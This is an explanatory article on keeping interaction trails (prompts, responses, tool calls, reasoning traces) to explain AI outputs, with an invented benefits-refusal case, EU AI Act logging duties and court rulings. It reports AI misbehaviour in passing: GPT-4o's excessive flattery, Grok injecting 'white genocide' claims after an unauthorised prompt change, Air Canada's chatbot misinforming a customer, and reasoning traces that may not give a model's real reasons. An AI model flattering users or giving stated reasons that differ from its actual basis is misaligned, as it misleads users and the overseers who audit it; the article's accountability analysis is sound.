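# Logging full prompts and responses to understand AI outputs: benefits, privacy costs and limits

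## What an interaction trail is and what people want to understand from it

An interaction trail is the stored sequence of prompts (the text that goes in), responses (the text that comes out) and intermediate steps from one use of an AI system. Organisations that use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep trails so that somebody can later work out how a wrong or disputed output came about. Some laws require records of this general kind. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*).

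"Understanding" an output can mean several different things, and an interaction trail helps with some of them much more than others, partly because of how a language model produces text.

### From prompt to response

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model then passes the prompt's token numbers through many layers of arithmetic to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. This arithmetic uses the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that the developer set by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting the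 weights to reduce its errors. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

The software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. *Heads or Tails* (2025) writes the probability of the next token, given all the tokens before it, as the distribution P(wₗ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₗ). A sampling function then takes this distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Each token therefore depends on the input, the output so far and a random number.

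The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model is about to write a recommendation and gives "refuse" a probability of 60% and "pay" 40%. At τ = 0.5 these become about 69% and 31%, and at τ = 2 about 55% and 45%. If the software always takes the most likely token, chance in principle plays no part. Under ordinary sampling, the same prompt can produce "refuse" on one run and "pay" on the next.

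After only this first stage of training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on example instructions with good answers and on people's rankings of rival answers, which makes replies that people prefer more likely. Barolo traces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, to this further training. The tendency is in the model's weights and affects every response, but no entry in a trail records it.

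People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The input to such a system usually includes more than the user's words. They are preceded by a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the organisation using the system and is not usually shown to the user. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, though the interface may hide or shorten it. Since every token the model writes becomes input for the next, the trace can change the answer, but it may not give the real reasons for it.

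A model needs an outside program to open a file or look up today's weather. To use one, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the program and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a model that works in many such steps, for instance searching a database, examining the results and searching again. Often one organisation, the provider, supplies such a system and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work. A shop whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's AI is a deployer.

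### An invented example: the hardship payment

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A benefits office makes one-off hardship payments to people who cannot meet an essential cost. Its caseworkers use an assistant from an outside provider. A woman applies for help with an overdue electricity bill, and a caseworker asks the assistant to assess her application. The assistant retrieves her file, which mentions a missed appointment, and recommends refusal. The caseworker accepts the recommendation and signs the refusal. The assistant leaves this trail:

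| Entry | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | Benefits office | Standing instructions to assess applications under the office's rules, recommend payment or refusal, and give a reason |
| 2. Prompt | Caseworker | Request to assess the woman's application |
| 3. Tool call | Model | Request to the case-file program for her file |
| 4. Tool result | Case-file program | Application form, electricity bill, one month's bank statement, and a note that she missed an appointment on 3 March |
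| 5. Tool call and result | Model and rules database | Request for the hardship rules, and their text: the office pays when an applicant cannot meet an essential cost from her own means |
| 6. Reasoning trace | Model | Mentions the overdue bill, the single bank statement and the missed appointment; concludes that the evidence of need is weak |
| 7. Response | Model | Recommendation to refuse, on the ground that the file does not show urgent need |

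Appointments do not matter under the rules in entry 5. The reasoning trace mentions the missed appointment, but the response does not. The caseworker's signature is not in the trail because it is part of the office's own case system.

Public agencies already use tools similar to this one. The Associated Press reported in March 2026 (*Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical*) that Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a tool run by Google for appeals over unemployment benefits, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. According to The Nevada Independent, the tool reviews all the information from an appeal hearing, checks the relevant state law and produces a ruling that a human referee must sign. Google is the tool's provider and the agency is its deployer.

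Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a more modest assistant in Colorado. It suggests follow-up topics and drafts questions for adjudicators to ask claimants or employers. In a randomised trial on past cases, it improved neither quality nor speed compared with adjudicators who worked unaided in the same test environment. The researchers also measured how long each decision took and how the adjudicators edited the drafts, which a trail like the one in the table does not record because it stops at the response.

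### Four questions about one refusal

An auditor who reviews the office's decisions will probably begin by asking what happened and who contributed. Did the assistant retrieve the right woman's file? Did the whole file reach the model, or only part of it? Who wrote the instruction to recommend payment or refusal, and did the caseworker change anything before signing? The trail is most useful for questions like these, although even in this small case the auditor needs a second record to see what the caseworker did.

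The applicant instead wants to know whether she lost the money because she missed the appointment, and so does the caseworker who has to defend the decision to her. The table shows that the model's input included the note about 3 March, along with the bill, the bank statement and the rules. It doesn't show which of these influenced the recommendation.

She is also asking whether the recommendation would have been different without the note, with everything else the same. Because the model's outputs are sampled, the answer may be a matter of degree. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 70 out of 100 runs with the note in the file and in 40 out of 100 without it. The note then made refusal a good deal more likely, but nobody could say that this particular refusal would not have happened without it.

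It is mainly engineers who need to know what happened inside the model. To repair the assistant, they may want to know how the calculation used the words "missed appointment" and whether it handles them the same way in other files. A trail contains the model's input and output text, but not the intermediate values that its layers compute for each token. One large open model that Barolo cites has 126 layers. The reasoning trace doesn't supply these values either, because it is also output text. An engineer who has the weights and the exact input can examine the values by running the calculation again, but a caseworker can't recover them from a printout of the table.

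The remaining question is how training and the design of the surrounding system made the model likely to answer this way. Engineers at the provider ask this, as do auditors who suspect a pattern, for example that the assistant treats any sign of unreliability as a reason to doubt need. One transcript is poor evidence for a pattern, and even much fuller records can leave the cause uncertain. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI could only hypothesize that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem, even though the company had far better access to its own training process than any customer would have.

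Design choices are sometimes easier to find, because one of them, the system prompt, can be recorded in the trail. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in the system prompt. A trail that included the system prompt would have contained the offending instruction, even though users could not see it. The system prompt can therefore be the answer to more than one question. If the benefits office had instructed the assistant to ask for missing bank statements before recommending anything, the woman might have received her payment. The lack of that instruction would be part of the explanation for her case, and it is also a design choice that affects every applicant.

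Ezell and colleagues use a related scheme that sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups: system factors, such as training data and system prompts; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent received; and what they call cognitive errors, which are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. In their scheme, user prompts and outside information are relevant only to contextual factors, while reasoning traces, responses and actions can be relevant to all three groups. Investigators can use the categories to form hypotheses to test, though Ezell and colleagues admit that the line between system and contextual factors can blur.

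The scheme does not replace the engineer's question, though. A cognitive error in this sense describes behaviour, and many different internal calculations could lead the assistant to give a missed appointment too much weight. Answering one of the four questions generally leaves the others open. The applicant could learn for certain that the note changed the outcome without anyone knowing how the model's weights produced that effect or what in the training caused it.

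### Usage logs and training records

An organisation can log its AI use without keeping an interaction trail. Many systems keep a usage log, which records which account used the system and when. A content log also records the prompts and responses. An interaction trail is a content log that includes the intermediate steps.

Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistants records the user, the time, the application, and the name and version of the model. For each file the assistant tried to open, it records the name, the sensitivity label and whether access succeeded. It lists each message by an ID number and marks it as a prompt or a response, but doesn't include the text. In Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents, Microsoft stores the chat text separately from the audit log and links the two by a thread number. An administrator can set the retention period for the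 text to zero days.

In the hardship case, a log of this type would show which caseworker used the assistant and when, and that the assistant opened the woman's file. It would not contain the recommendation or the reason for it.

Standard software also tends to keep the thinner record. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover how to record calls to language models, advise against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because these are sensitive and often large. Recording the contents of tool calls is also optional, but the conventions recommend recording the number of tokens and the temperature. A developer who keeps these defaults could therefore tell the auditor how long the assistant's answer to the caseworker was, but would have no copy of it.

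Ojewale and colleagues propose an "audit trail" that follows a model from the selection of its data through testing and approval to its release and later changes, and names whoever authorised each step. The term can be confusing because Microsoft's audit log records how a system is used, while this audit trail mainly records how the system was built and changed. Where it covers individual requests, it can keep hashes (digital fingerprints of a text, from which nobody can read the text) and redacted summaries, with references to fuller logs elsewhere.

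Such a record is relevant to the model's general tendencies, and it can show which version was in use on the day. It does not link a particular sentence in a response to a particular training document, because a model generates text from its weights rather than looking up answers. Deployers often cannot get the information anyway because, as Barolo notes, companies with proprietary models usually keep the detailed composition of their training data private.

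Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank's assistant steering a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Their audit trail lets the bank quickly establish the model version, the settings and the approvals. The bank still has to analyse its logs and interview its staff to find out why the customer received that advice.

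## The argument for keeping complete trails

People usually want organisations to keep every prompt and response because something went wrong and nobody could work out why. Their argument rests on four claims that they seldom separate.

1. A model's output depends on the input it received.
2. Software can record that input in full.
3. Memories fade and live systems change, so only a record from the time will do.
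4. A competent person who reads the record can see why the output arose.

If all of this is true, an organisation with complete trails can account for any output that somebody later questions. The claims about input, recording and memory are fairly strong, and engineers can fix many of their weaknesses. The claim about the reader is weaker, and the argument depends on it most.

### Input, recording and memory

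A language model calculates each token from the text before it, so even small details of the input can change the output. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changing only the prompt's formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A caseworker's recollection of roughly what she typed is therefore a poor substitute for the exact text.

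One objection is that an output also depends on the model's training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, distinguishes training data, which changes the model's weights, from users' queries, which do not. Of the two, an interaction trail covers only the queries.

This objection is weaker than it might seem, at least when the question compares two cases. Suppose that on the same afternoon the benefits office's assistant recommended refusing payment to the woman with the electricity bill and approving it for her neighbour. The same version of the model handled both files, so the difference between the recommendations must come from the inputs or from chance in the sampling. The objection does hold if the woman asks why the assistant takes a missed appointment into account at all.

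Everything a language model receives can be recorded, because it all passes through software that can copy it. The influences on a person's decision are harder to record. A human caseworker who refuses an application has read the file, but she has also talked to colleagues and half-remembered a similar case, and nobody could write all of that down. Ojewale and colleagues demonstrated how little work it takes to record a model's requests and responses. Their open-source recorder includes a small layer of code in front of the model that handles every request. It stores a hash of each request and response, the time the answer took and, if the organisation wants one, a short preview of the text. A developer could change this layer to store the whole text.

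The input is often spread across several organisations. The benefits office can copy its own system prompt, but the provider may add instructions that the office never sees, and may withhold the reasoning trace. Volume is also a problem. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of records, too many for anyone to read without filtering tools.

Suppose the woman appeals ten weeks later. The caseworker has handled several hundred files since. A colleague may have added two more bank statements to her file and deleted the note about 3 March. The provider may also have replaced the model, and Baltes and colleagues warn that commercial models can change while their version names stay the same. If the office ran the assistant again, it could be using a different model on a different file.

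Baltes and colleagues report a check of 85 papers on language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and came with supporting material. Only five of these had material complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. The other thirteen are good evidence for keeping more complete records, but the five that ran show that having enough material to repeat a procedure does not guarantee the same results.

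Even so, the record may not need to contain the full text. If the office's case-file program keeps old versions of every file, a log entry with the version number and time would let an auditor recover what the assistant read. That matters because data protection law limits how much personal information an organisation may store and for how long.

A record from the time is also weak evidence if somebody could have edited it since. Ojewale and colleagues deal with this by chaining the entries. The software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash, so changing or removing an entry later makes a check of the chain fail. The check can't detect an entry that was false or incomplete when the software wrote it.

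### What the reader has to supply

A competent reader can sometimes see what caused an output just by reading the trail. If the assistant had retrieved another applicant's file and cited that applicant's savings in its response, the auditor would hardly need a further test. Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa were similar, because its system prompt contained a matching instruction. In both cases, the output repeats or obeys something so specific that no other source is plausible. Such cases are the strongest support for the claim that reading the trail is enough.

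The actual refusal is harder. One auditor knows that appointments are irrelevant under the office's rules, sees the note about 3 March in both the file and the reasoning trace, and concludes that the note caused the refusal. Her colleague points to the single bank statement, which the reasoning trace also mentions and which a cautious human might have considered weak evidence. Both explanations are consistent with the entire trail. Each auditor has relied on a sense of how people reason to infer the cause, but the model may not have worked that way. A fuller trail would not necessarily settle the matter, and might give them more possible causes to disagree about.

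The argument therefore depends most on the claim that a competent reader can find the cause of an output from a complete trail. If a trail lacks the system prompt, engineers can start recording it, and if the office deletes trails too early, it can keep them longer. But if a competent reader cannot find the cause even from a perfect record, more recording of the same kind will not help. The office would still have good evidence of what happened and who took part, which may be reason enough to keep trails, though it is not the reason people usually give.

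### From flight recorders to audit trails

Much of the appeal of keeping complete trails comes from aviation. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

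The comparison works well for the claims about recording and memory, but less well for how people interpret the record. A flight recorder stores data such as altitude, speed and control positions, and investigators know from physics and long testing how an aircraft responds to its controls. They can also examine the wreckage and test their theories in a simulator. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model will treat a note about a missed appointment. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder also stores internal state, whereas an interaction trail stores only the text that went in or came out.

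The idea reached policy in April 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines call for developers to document their data, their algorithms and the decisions their systems make, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong. The group listed traceability and explainability as separate parts of transparency and expected traceability to make explanation easier. A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles that call for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that others can analyse a system's results and respond to inquiries. Both documents were published more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and their general recommendations don't include keeping the full text of every exchange.

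Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, compared documents of this kind in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) and worked out what they would require of software. By his demanding standard, people must be able to establish how a system worked, how it came to be built and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Stored transcripts would supply one part of that information.

Ojewale and colleagues cite Kroll but promise less. They describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Besides the bank's mortgage assistant, they imagine a hospital group whose assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up plans. After several months, the safety team notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting follow-up late. As at the bank, an audit trail would supply the versions, settings and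 approvals. The team would also want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits, and would still have to review the patients' charts.

Ojewale and colleagues state that their trails establish the order of events but do not provide a causal explanation. They also want logs to favour metadata over raw text to protect privacy. Their detailed plan for language models therefore does not call for complete trails, and it does not make the claim about the reader.

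Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, come closer to asking for complete trails. In one of their eight guidelines, they recommend that authors report session traces, which consist of interaction logs and runtime traces (records of what the software did as it ran). They also want fuller disclosure of prompts, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. They cite a review of 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering that gives some reason to think authors disclose too little. Every paper contained at least one pitfall specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

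Fields differ on how much to publish. Baltes and colleagues contrast their advice with guidelines from human–computer interaction, which take into account authors' time, costs and page limits and suggest disclosing a prompt according to how central it is to the paper's claims. They also discuss a survey of 105 members of software engineering programme committees, which select conference papers. The items these members considered essential match the advice from Baltes and colleagues on model versions, prompts and limitations, but the paper does not list session traces among the matches.

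A published log serves a different purpose from the benefits office's trail. Other researchers want to repeat a study and see whether its overall result holds, which they can do without explaining any single output. The research guidelines therefore support the claims about input, recording and memory, but offer little evidence on whether a reader can tell why the model produced a particular output.

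### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of the proposal a legal duty, though a narrower one than the proposal's supporters sometimes suggest. Article 12 governs what a high-risk system must be able to log, Article 19 obliges providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 sets the duties of deployers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping deployers monitor it in use. "Risk" here covers health, safety and fundamental rights. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change after release that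 the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The three purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects.

Article 12 prescribes minimum contents for one kind of system only, remote biometric identification, which covers uses such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must contain at least:

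- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 12 sets no such list for any other high-risk system. It does not mention prompts, responses or reasoning traces, so the Act does not expressly require anyone to keep full prompt text. A provider must decide which events are relevant to the three purposes, and it might reasonably conclude that it cannot detect harmful recommendations without storing some of the prompt or response text. Another provider might decide that a log of versions, times, files and errors is enough, and the article does not settle which of them is right.

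Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises two drafts, one European and one international. The international draft covers routine operation, automated monitoring and interventions by people. By VDE's account, the information to log includes error codes and messages, retries and other recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It imposes no fixed format. Much of this information would be of little use to the woman in the hardship case, because the assistant retrieved the file and the rules and produced a recommendation without any component failing or any error code. Neither standard was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed their progress.

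Providers under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26 must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep only the logs under their control, and other law, in particular data protection law, may set different rules. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, calls retention a shared obligation, since provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control. If the provider hosts the assistant and stores its logs, the benefits office may control few of them. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

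None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 without changing the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit assessment and decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises against counting on another delay, because the legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the completion of the standards.

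The Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office were in the EU and had introduced its assistant this year, it could go without the required logs until then, unless someone significantly redesigned the assistant after December 2027.

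### Delegation, checking and correction

The AI Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A record of inputs and outputs shows very little about whether those people did their job. In the hardship case, the trail ends with the recommendation, so it doesn't show whether the caseworker read the whole file and agreed, or signed within four seconds because forty other applications were waiting.

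*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) builds its case on this omission. Its argument is that many serious failures arise from the way people and systems share work, for example when nobody is sure who decides or when a check exists only on paper. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and the paper considers them insufficient to meet Article 12 for high-risk work of this kind. It proposes that logs also record:

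- when authority passes from one party to another;
- the system's declared role, and the role it played in practice;
- the points at which a person was supposed to check the work;
- episodes in which somebody noticed a mistake and corrected it;
- signals of grounding, meaning that person and system shared an understanding of the task;
- who owned the final decision.

For the benefits office, the second item might be the most revealing. If caseworkers accept 98 of every 100 recommendations without opening the file, the assistant is in effect making the decisions, even if the office calls it an adviser, and no single transcript would show this.

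The paper applies its scheme to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. The customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so there was little doubt about the words. The parties disagreed over who was responsible for them, and the airline even suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A full log of prompts and responses would have added little to that dispute.

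The argument describes convincingly what ordinary logs miss, but its reading of the law is more doubtful. The legislators required logs to identify the people who verify a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that they did not regard this as a general minimum. The separate duty of human oversight may be a better legal basis. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for small and medium-sized companies, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a rule for when to intervene, a route for passing problems upwards, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

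An office that logs how long each caseworker looks at a file learns whether caseworkers are really checking the files, but it also builds a tool for watching its staff. Ojewale and colleagues caution that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users.

### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European law offers an unusually direct test of the claim about the reader, because the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has had to decide what an explanation of an automated decision must achieve. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman (CK in the judgment) after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people like her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".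 Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. An Austrian court found that this did not explain how the company had arrived at the score.

A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, appointed an expert to specify what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert called for the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

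The Court of Justice took a different approach. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

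A complete interaction trail is close to a detailed description of every step. If the benefits office printed all seven entries and posted them to the woman, she would learn which information reached the assistant, which is part of what the court asks for. She would not learn how the assistant used it. She would have to guess at the role of the missed appointment, as the two auditors did, though she has less experience of such documents.

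The office could send her only the assistant's stated ground, that her file does not show urgent need. This is short and clear, but the court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and nobody has established that the stated ground is the real one. The note about 3 March appears in the reasoning trace but not in the response, so the office should be cautious about relying on that ground. An explanation has to be both intelligible and true, but the raw trail is not intelligible and the model's own summary may not be true.

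Under the ruling, the technical record can still be useful to supervisory authorities and courts. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a rule just because a trade secret is at stake. An authority that receives the complete trail could use it to check a simpler explanation. However, the Austrian expert asked for a year of other scores, which suggests that one person's record may not be enough even for a specialist.

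It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to assistants like the one in the benefits office. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and in this office a caseworker signs the decision. The court interpreted that condition broadly in an earlier judgment. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer. By analogy, the rule might still apply to the office, despite the signature, if its caseworkers nearly always follow the recommendation. To find out whether they do, a court would need the records of checking and correction that an ordinary trail leaves out.

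Dun & Bradstreet had a formula, so it could change one of CK's details, recalculate the score and tell her the result. The benefits office has no such formula. Its trail preserves the file as the assistant received it, but to test whether the note about 3 March made a difference, somebody would have to run the assistant many times with and without the note and count the refusals.

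## What a complete trail would have to contain

Rerunning the benefits office's assistant with and without the note about 3 March is informative only if everything else is the same as in the original run. This suggests that a trail is complete if someone with access to the same model could use it to recreate the conditions that produced the output. The new output doesn't have to match the original word for word, because random variation between runs can change it even under identical conditions.

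A record with fairly little detail can pass if it points to file versions that the office still keeps. But "conditions" covers everything that affected the probability of each token, including software on the provider's servers that customers never see.

| Layer | Who normally holds it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | User and deployer | The exact request |
| System prompt | Deployer for its own part, provider for anything it adds | Instructions behind behaviour that no user asked for |
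| Conversation memory | Deployer or provider, depending on who stores the conversation | Earlier messages and saved facts that the model was still using |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer's file system, or an outside website | What the model read, which may differ from what the document says now |
| Tool calls and results | Whoever runs the tools, usually the deployer | What the model did, and whether an error began in the tool |
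| Reasoning trace | Provider | Text that the model wrote and then used in its answer |
| Model version | Provider; the deployer usually has only a name | Any assurance that a replay uses the same weights |
| Sampling settings | Provider, or deployer where it can choose them | The odds of each possible answer |
| Serving software | Provider | Faults and variations that arise on the servers |
| What the human then did | Deployer, often in a separate system | Whether anybody checked, changed or ignored the output |

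The last layer isn't strictly part of the test, because the caseworker's signature came after the recommendation and could not have influenced it. An auditor still needs that layer to find out who refused the payment.

### What the deployer sends and what the model reads

Most deployers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The obvious way to keep a trail is to copy each request and reply as it passes through the API, but even a perfect copy of a request can differ from what the model read.

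A deployer's log of its own requests can be incomplete when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI lets a deployer continue a conversation by sending only the new message and the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers supply the rest. *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide to reasoning in its Gemini models, describes a similar arrangement. A deployer that logs its own requests in this mode records new messages and IDs, and the IDs are useful only while the provider keeps the conversation.

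A deployer can instead resend the whole history each time, but the provider may still remove parts of it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in *Thinking* that with some older Claude models, its API removes the reasoning from earlier turns before the model reads the conversation. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a different model family and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, also if someone has edited the history before that reasoning. OpenAI's reply can include the reason for each removal, and a careful deployer would log that field too.

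Settings can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI's customers choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning and, on newer models, can change the level partway through a conversation. The effort field in OpenAI's replies still contains the original setting after a change. An engineer who copied that field into the trail could record "low" for an answer produced at "high".

The deployer may have no sampling settings to record. Anthropic's recent models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature, and since the API version of 21 October 2026, a request that includes any temperature, even the default, fails on every Claude model. This removes one source of error from the deployer's trail, but it also means that only Anthropic knows for certain which settings applied.

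The deployer also cannot record how busy the provider's servers were, which can affect the output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them, even if the software always takes the most likely token. The lab describes how to rewrite the arithmetic so that batch size has no effect, but this makes it somewhat slower, and only whoever runs the servers can do it.

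### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Of the entries in the hardship trail, a real office would be least likely to have entry 6, the reasoning trace. If its assistant ran on a current hosted model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the office would get at most a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI does not reveal the raw reasoning of these models. It provides a summary only to customers who ask for one, and some must verify their organisation first. Anthropic has a second model write the summary, and no setting returns the original reasoning. By default, its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field instead of the summary. Google returns only the final answer unless the customer requests a summary. A deployer could therefore log everything it received from any of the three companies and still have no record of the model's reasoning.

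The deployer often receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which it can't read but can send back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's programming agent had saved on his machine. He expected to find the reasoning but found a 600-character encrypted signature and no text.

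Encrypted reasoning passes the completeness test only for the original customer, whose model can use it even if the auditor can't read it. The encrypted blocks from four of Anthropic's models, including Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and OpenAI discards reasoning that another organisation tries to reuse. If the benefits office gave its trail to an outside auditor, the auditor couldn't use those entries in its own account.

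OpenAI describes its restrictions on reuse as a safeguard against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. But VentureBeat reported an outcry among developers when Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance. His reply addressed concerns about performance, but developers who had used the raw reasoning to find faults had still lost it.

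Whether to return a model's full reasoning is a commercial choice, and practice has varied. In October 2025, Anthropic still returned the full reasoning of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and invited customers who needed it for Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, published by OpenAI, explains how hosts of these models can pass on the raw reasoning. A benefits office that considered this reasoning essential could use an open-weight model, though that model would probably be less capable.

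How much the loss matters depends on the case. If a summary of the hardship trace left out the missed appointment, the auditor would have no sign that the model had considered it. She would still know that the note was in the file, but nothing would single it out from the rest. The full trace would at least give her a reason to look into it.

A summary can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one type of summary had started to come back empty on some models. Deployers can detect such a gap if they log the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports for each response even when it withholds the text. A trail with 3,000 reasoning tokens and no summary is missing something. Without the count, a blank entry could just as well mean that the model did no reasoning.

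### Grok's changed instructions

A user's own log may contain little of what shaped an answer, as the Grok incident of May 2025 shows. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

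Users soon saw the result. When one asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to "white genocide" in South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Another user asked what the baseball player Max Scherzer earned and also got an explanation of the alleged genocide. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported.

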